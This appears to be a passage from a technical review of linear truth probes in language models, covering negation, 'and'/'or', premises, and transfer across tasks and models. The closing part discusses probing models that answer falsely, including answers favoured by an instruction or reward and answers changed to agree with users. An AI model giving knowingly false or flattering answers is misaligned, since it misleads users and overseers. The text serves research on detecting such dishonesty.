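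The results are in d′, a measure of how well scores separate two groups. Zero is chance level, and negative values mean that the order is reversed. Laubrock calculates d′ from AUROC as √2 · z(AUROC), where z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Each d′ therefore corresponds to one AUROC, which is given in brackets.

| Model | Probe trained on negated statements | Probe trained on simple statements | Model's own answers |
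|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | at maximum (1.00) | −1.28 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.71) |
| OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | at maximum (1.00) | 0.69 (0.69) | 3.36 (0.99) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, base | at maximum (1.00) | −1.43 (0.16) | −0.88 (0.27) |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned | at maximum (1.00) | 3.05 (0.98) | at maximum (1.00) |

The probe trained on simple statements reversed in both base models and recovered after fine-tuning. Since the method and the statements were the same, the difference must come from the model, which supports Bao and colleagues. The difference also doesn't depend on model size, because fine-tuning hardly changes the number of parameters. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which are about as large, already answered the negated questions perfectly.

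But the first column supports Bürger and colleagues just as strongly. In the same base models where the probe trained only on affirmative statements reversed, a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly. The information was linearly available, but the affirmative training data pointed the first probe in the wrong direction. The kind of probe seems to matter little, as Bao and colleagues say, but the statements used to train it can matter as much as the model does.

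Laubrock interprets the reversed direction as encoding whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of "not". That matches the meaning of t_P in the Paris example. The Apertus base model's answers were reversed too, so it may have used this feature to answer questions, but Laubrock didn't check whether the answers and the feature agreed statement by statement.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 activations at the statement's tokens reproduced 82% of the improvement in the answers. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the effect didn't depend on the model having already processed the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement. In Apertus, the statement's tokens accounted for at most 23% of the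 improvement, and most of the change was in the words after the statement.

This difference affects how to interpret the recovery in the table. The probes read the point where the model is about to answer. After fine-tuning, the direction that separated true from false at that point was also the direction along which the answers varied. The affirmative-only probe may therefore have recovered partly because it was reading the model's upcoming answer, which was now correct. Repeating the test at the full stop of each statement, in a prompt that doesn't ask about truth, would avoid this problem.

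The training data may explain the improvement. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained about 2,700 requests to judge whether something is true or false, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus, often with negated statements. However, nobody has tested this explanation by retraining the models without these examples.

### How a model combines "not" with the rest

Work on how models compute negation helps explain why t_P exists. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which "mammal" is a better continuation than "frog". They wrote 162 questions in four formats each and tested six open-weight models.

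The models ranked the right word first in 92% to 97% of cases with the positive versions of the prompts, but in only 45% to 58% with "not". They evidently did process the negation, because inserting "not" shifted their output towards the right word in 95% to 98% of cases, though often by too little to change which word ranked first.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues traced the steps:

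1. Attention copies information about "not" to the position of the negated word, "amphibian".
2. Attention in the middle layers carries a representation of the whole phrase "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt. This representation promotes words such as "mammal".
3. The same attention also suppresses "amphibian" itself, though to a lesser extent.
4. Other attention heads in later layers promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", as if "not" were absent.

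Blocking attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. With attention blocked, later layers could no longer bring in information from earlier words. The best layer was always in the second half of the network.

Zhou and colleagues didn't fit truth probes, so applying their findings to the reversal requires an inference. In "The city of Paris is not in France", the model can recognise the match between Paris and France as soon as it has processed "France", but it needs further layers to combine that match with "not" and work out that the sentence is false. Until then, the activation would mostly encode the match, and an affirmative-only probe would classify the sentence as true. This fits both the reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Laubrock's finding that the repair in OLMo 2 and Apertus mainly involved layers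 9 to 16 of 32.

Probing a later layer may not avoid the problem, because the association with the negated word returns near the final layer. Performance also depends on the task. Qwen3 was 56% accurate on Zhou and colleagues' negated completions, while the Qwen3 base model in Laubrock's study made no errors when asked directly whether negated statements were true. Models seem to use the same information differently when predicting the next word than when judging a finished sentence.

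### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues next trained probes on all the simple statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on all six topics. The probes did noticeably better with "and" than with "or" on animals, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary. In the earlier experiments on compound sentences, the CCS probes also did worse with "or".

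A probe can pass this test even if its output doesn't depend on whether a sentence uses "and" or "or". Suppose the probe's score is the number of true parts in the sentence. In the "and" dataset, true sentences score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, so every true sentence ranks above every false one and AUROC is 1. In the "or" dataset, true sentences score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0, so AUROC is again 1.

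A probe that detects only whether the last part is true also does well. Every true "and" sentence ends in a true part, as do a third of the false ones if the possible combinations of true and false parts are equally common. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC is then 0.83 for both "and" and "or". Both shortcuts would easily pass a threshold of 0.5.

To rule them out, one can take two statements of which exactly one is true and join them in both ways:

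- Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain.
- Cats are mammals or Paris is in Spain.

If one part of a sentence is true and the other is false, the sentence is true when "or" joins them and false when "and" does. A probe that counts true parts, or responds only to the last part, gives both versions the same score. Testing many such pairs would show whether the score depends on the connecting word. The test would also have to rule out a score that rises whenever "or" appears, for example by including pairs in which both parts are true or both are false, where changing the word should make no difference.

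### From statements to questions

Probes trained on simple statements also worked on questions with proposed answers. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and paired each question with the right answer and one wrong answer. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they used 20 answers per question that Llama-3.1-8B itself generated. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt generally improved AUROC. On MMLU, giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference.

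Surprisingly, probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC on new MMLU questions than probes trained on the simple statements. Bao and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because a model's answers to exam questions are often uncertain, which makes the labels on those questions a less reliable guide to what the model represents than labels on easy facts.

As a practical test, the researchers used a probe to filter generated TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones. About four out of five of the answers it rejected were wrong.

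Probes trained on statements also transferred to tasks where the correct answer depends on a passage in the prompt, such as answering questions about a text or summarizing news articles. In these tasks, an answer can be correct about the passage even if the passage is false. The probes therefore respond at least partly to the preceding text in the prompt, which raises the question of how they combine it with the model's existing knowledge.

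### Putting a premise before the claim

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied this by placing related sentences before a claim and measuring how the probe's output changed. One prompt asks whether the shortest period of daylight in New York is in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The claim is that one of the answers is correct. A truth score should then behave as follows:

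| Premise | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | It rises, or stays if it is already high |
| Contradicts the claim | It falls, or stays if it is already low |
| Concerns something else, or consists of random characters | It stays the same |
| Supports the claim, but the prompt calls the premise incorrect | It depends on whether the model trusts the prompt or its own knowledge |

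The last case has two defensible outcomes. If the model relies on the prompt, the statement being scored loses its support, and its score should be no higher than without the premise. If the model relies on what it learned in training, it still represents New York as being in the northern hemisphere, and the score should stay as high as when the prompt affirmed the premise.

Schouten and colleagues tested logistic regression, the difference between averages, CCS, and a new variant of CCS, Contrast Consistent Reflection. The variant searches for a flat boundary across which the two texts of each pair are mirror images, and it converges more reliably than CCS. They trained each probe either on claims without premises or on claims with affirmed premises. They used two datasets: EntailmentBank, which contains school science like the daylight question, and SNLI, which contains descriptions of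 pictures that the model can't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet".

These are average outputs for Llama-2-7b, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

| Data and probe | Premises in training? | Supporting premise | Supporting premise called incorrect | No premise | Contradicting premise | Error from unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
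| Science, logistic regression | no | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Science, logistic regression | yes | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Science, difference of averages | no | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Science, difference of averages | yes | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Science, reflection | no | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Science, reflection | yes | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
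| Pictures, logistic regression | no | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Pictures, logistic regression | yes | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Supporting and contradicting premises moved the average scores in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises, although the reflection probe's scores hardly changed in that case. Training with premises made the effect much larger.

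The last column divides how far an unrelated premise moved the score by how far the relevant one did, and should be zero. For the probes trained without premises it was close to 1, meaning that an irrelevant sentence had about as large an effect as a relevant one. Random characters had similar effects. The ratio can exaggerate the problem for a probe that barely reacts to relevant premises, such as the reflection probe, but it is also high for logistic regression, which reacts strongly.

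This can be consistent with the MMLU result, where wrong examples in the prompt hardly mattered, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank right and wrong answers overall. Individual scores can move up and down by a fair amount without changing the AUROC or an average much.

Premises labeled incorrect in the prompt are another test of negation. On the science questions, the scores fell most of the way back to 0.5, which is between the two defensible outcomes. On the pictures, they stayed high. For the probe trained without premises, labeling the supporting description incorrect slightly raised the score, from 0.67 to 0.71. The model can't see the picture, so the prompt is its only source of information about it. An incorrect description should therefore support "The children are wet" less strongly than a correct one does, although it may still be partly right, and perhaps the picture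 shows children doing something else.

The instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B distinguished more strongly between affirmed and negated premises in its later layers than the base version did. Schouten and colleagues take this to mean that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat statements in the prompt as true, even those it would otherwise treat as false.

They also tested whether the direction affects the model's reasoning. In Llama-2-13b, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, then measured the claim's position along the same direction. Scores for supported claims fell by up to about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted claims rose. The direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than the other two. So a premise's position along the direction partly determines the position of the claim that follows from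 it, as expected if the direction represents truth. The effect is modest, and other parts of the model must contribute too.

Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by premises, so a truth score always applies to a claim in its context. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar point about asking a model questions. Everything in the prompt can influence the answer, and no wording of the question avoids this. A reasonable precaution is to score each claim several times with different irrelevant sentences in front of it. A difference between two claims' scores means little if it is smaller than the variation these sentences cause.

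### When a consistent score is a belief

These tests bear on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Laubrock's base models did well on some criteria and poorly on others. A probe trained on negated statements was perfectly accurate, so the models contained information about whether those statements were true. But decoding was not uniform, because the direction that worked for simple statements gave reversed results for negated ones. The models also made poor use of the information, as their own answers were much less accurate than the probe.

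After fine-tuning, Apertus met the criteria much better. One direction worked for both kinds of statement, and its answers were correct. OLMo 2 answered nearly as well, but its simple-statement probe reached an AUROC of only 0.69 on negated statements, so a single direction still didn't fit both kinds well. Herrmann and Levinstein treat each criterion as a matter of degree, so one can say that fine-tuning made both models more belief-like without deciding at what point they acquired a belief.

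Bürger and colleagues' account suggests that a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements might find a general truth direction that satisfies uniformity even in the base models. But if the training data includes negated statements, getting new ones right shows only that some direction fits both kinds, not that the probe has generalised to a logical relation it wasn't trained on. The same applies to CCS, because its loss rewards consistency under negation.

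Evidence of coherence therefore has to come from relations not used in training. Researchers who train a probe on affirmative and negated statements can still test it on "and" and "or" statements with exactly one true part, or on statements with supporting or irrelevant premises added. They should choose the layer before looking at these results, because choosing the layer where a relation holds best has much the same effect as training on that relation.

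## Transferring a probe to other tasks and other models

A probe that handles "not" and "and" in sentences about cities may still fail on arithmetic, on film reviews or in another model. Researchers use the word "transfer" for at least four different tests:

| Question | What to run | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the probe work on new topics? | Fit it to statements about cities and test it on statements about animals | The direction isn't specific to one subject |
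| Does it work on new kinds of task? | Fit it to film reviews and test it on equations or yes–no questions | The direction isn't specific to one format or set of labels |
| Does the recipe work on another model? | Repeat the whole procedure and fit a new probe | The method can find truth in both models |
| Does one model's direction work in another? | Fit the probe in one model and apply the same weights to the other's activations | Both models encode truth along the same direction |

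Fitting a new probe to another model is the least demanding of these, because only the procedure has to carry over. In the other tests the weights stay fixed, and the result is hard to interpret without a second probe trained with labels on the target itself:

| AUROC of the target's own probe | AUROC of the transferred probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The direction carries over |
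| High | Near 0.5 | The target separates along a different direction |
| High | Near 0 | The direction carries over with its sign reversed |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The target's activations barely separate true from false, so there is nothing to transfer to |

### What centring gives away

When a CCS probe is tested on a new dataset, the averages that CCS subtracts can come from the old dataset or the new one. Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately. This needs no labels, but it does use information about the new dataset.

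For a contrast pair, the probe answers "Yes" when

w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) > w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

so the averages act as a threshold. Suppose that, along w, the word "positive" lies 3 above "negative", while "Yes" lies 1 below "No". Truth adds 2 to the difference if the first answer is correct and subtracts 2 if it isn't. On new yes–no questions the raw differences are then 1 and −3. With the threshold from balanced film reviews, which is 3, the probe answers "No" every time and scores 50%. With the threshold from the new questions, which is −1 if the answers are balanced, it gets everything right.

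AUROC would be 1 in both cases. Accuracy with the new averages tests mostly the direction, while accuracy with the old averages also tests the threshold. The result with the old averages is the relevant one for a monitor that has to judge one statement at a time, because it has no batch to average.

### The grid of ten datasets

Burns and colleagues trained a CCS probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. On most datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as a probe trained on that dataset. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.2% without transfer. They suggest that easy tasks make good training data because correct and incorrect answers differ more clearly in the activations. But they report a standard error of up to 0.8 points for such averages, so the 0.6-point advantage could easily be due to chance.

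The grid is good evidence against one simple explanation, that CCS learns which of a dataset's two labels is more often correct. Such a probe would not be expected to work on a dataset with different labels. Burns and colleagues also note that training on film reviews and training on encyclopedia topics gave similar transfer accuracy, and they conclude that CCS finds a functionally similar direction each time. This is plausible, but two probes can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

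However, the grid can't show whether a probe's answers reverse on a new dataset. Each test set is scored with whichever of the two signs gives higher accuracy, so a probe that got every answer backwards would receive a perfect score. Roger's untrained probes also reached 75% on easy datasets when their signs were chosen this way, so part of the transfer accuracy may reflect how prominent truth is in the target dataset.

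### A ladder of harder tasks

Poulis and colleagues scored transfer with AUROC and a fixed sign, so their results do show reversals. They built nine sets of statements that take progressively more steps to check, six about cities and three about arithmetic. The false equations are off by at most 10, so a wrong answer isn't obvious. They fitted a linear probe to labelled statements at every layer and tested it on the other sets at the same layer.

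The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The last column gives the share of total variance in the layer 25 activations that lies along the probe's direction.

| Set | Example | Where truth becomes separable | Variance along the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Paris is in France. | Early | 17.0% |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle | 13.6% |
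| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | Early to middle | 29.3% |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle | 3.3% |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late | 1.1% |
| F5 | As F4, but with six cities and a count for each of two countries | Late | 1.1% |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late | 0.7% |
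| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late | 0.5% |

The layer matters even for transfer between F0 and F1. In layers 4 to 10, the F0 probe separated true from false F0 statements almost perfectly but reversed them on negated statements, with an AUROC close to 0. In later layers, the same kind of probe separated both kinds of statement correctly.

Poulis and colleagues traced this change with the two directions from *Truth is universal*, one for truth in general and one that flips with polarity. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing, and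 that researchers who study only one layer can mistake such a stage for a property of the whole model.

At layer 25, the F0 probe transferred well to negations and conjunctions but poorly to F4 and F5. Poulis and colleagues describe F3 as an exception in their main text but group it with the hard sets in an appendix. With only two cities, a model can check each one separately instead of counting, which may be why F3 resembles a conjunction.

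Training on a harder set didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, where F4's own probe reached 0.82. So the F4 activations did contain information about truth, but along a direction that the F3 probe missed. The performance of F4's own probe dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and dropped only slightly further with four or five. This suggests that the main difficulty is counting rather than the length of the list. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

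Arithmetic probes did better on the city statements. One trained on single-operation equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2, although the equations contain no cities, countries or "not". This is better evidence for a shared truth feature than transfer between two sets of city sentences, where similar wording could help. The high score may also be partly due to how easy F0 to F2 are to separate, since truth accounts for 14% to 29% of their variance and even a rough direction can then distinguish true statements from false ones.

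The small shares for counting and arithmetic are a problem for PCA and CCS, which work only if truth is among the largest differences. Pairing cancels other variation, so the share among paired differences may be much higher, but Poulis and colleagues used single statements and didn't measure it.

The study found the same boundary between easy and hard sets in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. All four models date from 2024, and none was trained for long step-by-step reasoning. The study also didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so a low AUROC could mean that the model can't solve the task in one pass, or that it stores the result somewhere other than the final token.

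### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, and read the activation at the last token. For F0 to F2, the resulting directions were almost at right angles to those from plain statements. Different wordings of the request for a judgement gave closely aligned directions.

Probes fitted to plain statements transferred unevenly to the new prompt. Their performance dropped sharply at certain layers on F0 and F1, and was consistently much worse on F3 to F5. The arithmetic probes' performance dropped less. When Poulis and colleagues instead trained new probes on the prompts with instructions, the one-operation arithmetic probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on F0 to F2 and the two-operation probe reached 0.96, but the new probes still did poorly on the hard counting sets.

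In the control experiments, replacing the final colon with a full stop changed almost nothing. Removing the word "Answer" gave directions close to those for plain statements, even though the question was still in the prompt. Putting a nonsense phrase before the statement and "Answer:" after it also moved the directions, but less far, and didn't improve transfer. So the effect seems to depend on both a request for a judgement and a cue to give it.

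One likely reason is that a probe at "Answer:" can detect the model's upcoming verdict, as Laubrock's probes may have done. Tasks with the same two verdicts would then share a direction. This makes transfer look better without showing that the model represents truth the same way when it is only processing a statement. It is safer to fit a probe on the kind of prompt it will later be used on, or to test it on both kinds.

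### Training on many datasets

If a probe trained on one dataset picks up its quirks, training on many datasets should average them out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task. They trained on 41 datasets and tested on the other eight, which cover short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The model was LLaMA2-7b-chat, released in 2023.

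Their probe differs from most in this field, because it doesn't use the activation at a single layer. They first fitted a small probe to the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. For each training dataset they kept the most accurate one or two heads, and then joined the outputs of all the selected heads into one long vector. Here are the average accuracies on the eight test datasets, in percent:

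| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets, none from the tested kind of task | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| The same, plus other datasets from the tested kind of task | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| The same, plus the tested dataset itself | 79.1 | 71.6 |

The first probe in the table scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA, so most of what it learned did not transfer. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at zero for every dataset, and a misplaced threshold could explain part of the drop. With 41 datasets, the probe did better than asking the model whether the answer was correct, which gave 64.8%.

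Adding more kinds of task generally helped more than adding examples of each. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This is consistent with the main problem being quirks of individual datasets, since all 800 examples from one dataset share its quirks.

Liu and colleagues call their results a positive sign that a universal truthfulness hyperplane exists. An average of 70% on new tasks does suggest something shared, but results for the difference of averages ranged from 58.5% to 82.6%. Logistic regression also gained eight points when it could train on the tested dataset, so a good deal of the usable signal was specific to each dataset. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers, which may share a style that a probe can learn. That objection applies less to datasets that came with their own wrong answers, such as the science questions in SciQ, where the difference of averages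 did best.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: true by definition, true of the world, logically valid, true in a work of fiction, and ethically acceptable. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four, but they did little better than chance (AUROCs of about 0.55) at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

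Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where transfer from a single dataset fails. One does exist in the sense that a single set of weights works everywhere, but this doesn't require a shared feature. As Ying and colleagues mention, one coordinate could encode truth only for factual statements and another only for answers given to users. A probe that adds the two coordinates would classify both kinds of text, although neither coordinate works outside its own domain. Ruling this out requires a probe that succeeds on a kind of text absent from its training data, as in the second row of Liu and colleagues' results.

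Ying and colleagues also showed that good accuracy on one domain is weak evidence that a probe will transfer. They repeatedly fitted a probe to several domains at once and removed its direction from the activations. New probes then fitted to a single domain still classified that domain accurately but were close to chance on all the others. So activations contain both widely shared directions and narrow ones, and an ordinary probe may use a mixture of the two.

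### When different directions give the same answers

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues against a universal truth direction. It compares probes trained separately on different tasks and finds that most pairs have a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer succeeds only between aligned probes. Poulis and colleagues point out that this line of work tests whether the model's own output is correct rather than whether a given statement is true. A cosine similarity of 0.5 also corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is far from orthogonal.

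Cosine similarity can also be misleading, because it weights all dimensions equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the other two, the probes give nearly identical scores, because both depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

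Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

(w_A)ᵀΣw_B / √( (w_A)ᵀΣw_A · (w_B)ᵀΣw_B )

In the example, this measure is 0.999. Across the pairs of datasets tested, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%.

The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, which makes the 98% less surprising. The target's own probe is nearly perfect, so another probe does well on the target to the extent that the two probes' scores agree. The measure still describes the geometry better than cosine similarity does, and it explains how probes at wide angles to each other can be interchangeable. But it can't predict transfer to an unlabeled task, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that task.

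### Typos, word order and translation

Changing a statement's spelling or word order can make its truth harder for a probe to detect, even if the claim stays the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements and exam questions by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating the text into French or Spanish, or negating it. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

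They trained a new probe on each altered dataset and tested it on other text altered in the same way, so the probes didn't have to transfer. A low score therefore means that true and false statements have become harder to separate along any direction. They measured how unusual the altered text was using perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step.

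In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all the methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true–false statements. AUROC fell steadily as typos, punctuation and odd word order raised the perplexity. Translation reduced it even more, although it hardly changed the perplexity. The decline was about as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly as on the full set, so gaps in the model's knowledge weren't the only cause.

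Negation made no difference to the nonlinear probes when their training data included negated statements, which agrees with Laubrock's results for probes trained this way. For typos, however, changing the direction won't help if the target's own probe fails too.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training data. Separability clearly drops, but there are less drastic explanations. A typo in the name of a city or a chemical element can remove information the claim depends on, and machine translation may change the meaning of a short sentence. The activation probes also used only the last token, and with unusual word order or added punctuation, the model may complete its judgement at a different token. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes are unnatural, and that ordinary paraphrases would be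 a better test but are hard to produce automatically.

In the Llama 3.1 family, the nonlinear probe lost accuracy fastest in the 70-billion-parameter model, while asking the model directly became slightly more robust as model size increased. Larger models therefore don't necessarily make probes more robust to wording.

### The same recipe on other models

When people claim that a method "works across models", they usually mean that it works when refitted to each one. In Burns and colleagues' results, architecture was a poor predictor of how close CCS came to a model's supervised ceiling. CCS came within 8 points of the ceiling on both DeBERTa, an encoder, and UnifiedQA, an encoder–decoder model, but fell 18 points short on RoBERTa, another encoder.

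Liu and colleagues repeated their recipe on two other models. With the difference of averages, accuracy on new tasks was 77.1% for the Mistral-7B base model and 73.9% for LLaMA2-13b-chat, compared with 70.5% for LLaMA2-7b-chat. They see a trend towards a clearer truthfulness hyperplane in more advanced models. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since the best result came from one of the smaller ones. Bao and colleagues' results on negation also fit the trend, but in both studies the models differ in more than size.

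The choice of layer also can't be copied between models by number. Layer 13 is halfway through a model with 26 layers but less than a third of the way through one with 42, so Poulis and colleagues compared layers by relative depth. Even so, instructions improved transfer for probes trained on arithmetic in Llama, but mainly for those trained on counting in Gemma.

### From a base model to its post-trained versions

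For actual transfer between models, the best evidence concerns versions of the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the Llama-3.1-8B base model with two descendants, one fine-tuned on example conversations (SFT) and the fully post-trained Instruct version. They fitted a difference-of-averages probe to five datasets and tested it on a sixth. These are the accuracies in percent:

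| Test statements | SFT, own probe | SFT, base model's probe | Instruct, own probe | Instruct, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical elements | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

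The base model's probe did about as well as each later model's own. The differences ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 points, and the average slightly favoured the base model's probe. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also switched the later models' answers between TRUE and FALSE about as effectively as their own directions did. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B.

Unlike the truth direction, a direction for refusing requests transferred poorly from the base model to the Instruct model. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. So features don't automatically survive post-training, and the truth direction's transfer reflects something specific to truth.

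The prompts limit what can be concluded from this. Each contained four examples already labelled TRUE or FALSE, and the probe read the last token before the model's own answer. Its direction may therefore encode whether the model is about to answer TRUE, which would also explain why it steers the answers so well. None of the six test sets contained negated statements, on which Laubrock found that a probe for simple statements reversed in two base models and recovered after fine-tuning.

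Ying and colleagues found a different change when they trained separate probes in base and chat models and tested whether probes for ordinary truth could detect answers adapted to the user's opinion. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but in the chat versions it was 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B. The two studies are compatible because post-training can leave the direction for simple facts in place while moving other kinds of falsehood away from it. A probe taken from a base model should therefore be tested again on the kind of text it will be used to classify.

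Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct, then applied the old probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on new tasks rose from 69.2% to 75.2% with logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% with the difference of averages. The fine-tuning used the same 41 datasets as the probe, so it may have strengthened the feature the probe detects.

### Why a vector can't move between unrelated models

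The first obstacle to transferring a probe between unrelated models is that their activations can differ in size. A direction from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, but an activation from Gemma-2-9b has 3,584, so their dot product is undefined.

A probe trained on one model can't be expected to work on a separately trained model, even if their activations are the same size, because the order of the coordinates is arbitrary. Swapping coordinates 1 and 2 of a model's activations, and making the same swap in every weight that writes to or reads from them, leaves its outputs exactly the same. But a probe that found truth in coordinate 1 now measures whatever used to be in coordinate 2. With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two models trained from different random starts end up with the same one. Fine-tuning, however, starts from the base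 model's weights and usually changes them only moderately, so the coordinates keep most of their meaning.

One possible way round this is to learn a translation. One runs the same texts through both models and fits a matrix M that predicts model A's activations from model B's:

h_A ≈ M h_B

The probe w from model A then becomes Mᵀw in model B, because w · (M h_B) = (Mᵀw) · h_B. The shared texts don't need truth labels, but many texts are needed because a matrix between Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B has about 14.7 million entries.

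Fitting M by ordinary least squares amounts to training a new probe in model B, with the scores that model A's probe gives the texts as labels. The vector Mᵀw is exactly what one gets by fitting a linear regression that predicts those scores from B's activations. This can work whenever B encodes whatever A's probe detects, which might be truth but might equally be sentiment or popular opinion, and it can copy the first probe's mistakes. Success would show that both models contain the same information, but not that they organise it in the same way.

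Du and colleagues moved directions only between versions of one model, and Burns, Liu, Poulis, Ying and their colleagues fitted new probes whenever they changed to an unrelated model. None of them tested a learned mapping between models, so it is unclear how well a truth direction would work after being mapped. A convincing test would fit the mapping on ordinary text, then evaluate the mapped direction on statements that separate truth from the likely distractors, such as negated facts and common misconceptions. It would also compare the mapped direction with a probe fitted directly in the second model from a few labels, which may well be the easier option.

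## Reading the probe when the model's answer is false

When a model answers a question correctly, a probe that detects its upcoming answer does as well as a probe that detects the truth. Burns and colleagues proposed CCS for cases where the model's answer differs from the truth. To find out which one a probe follows, researchers get a model to answer falsely on questions it can answer correctly, then score the probe on those questions. Measured against the truth, the AUROC is 1 if the probe follows the truth and 0 if it follows the output. Scoring all questions together can hide the difference. If the model is wrong on one question in ten, a probe that follows its output is still 90% accurate.

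### Why the answer is false

Suppose a model answers "No" to "Does the Earth travel around the Sun?" It may have learned the wrong answer and give it whenever anyone asks, like a person who is sincerely mistaken. It may answer "Yes" to an ordinary prompt but "No" to this one because an instruction or a reward favours a false answer. Or it may be playing an ancient astronomer, and the false answer correctly reflects what that character would say.

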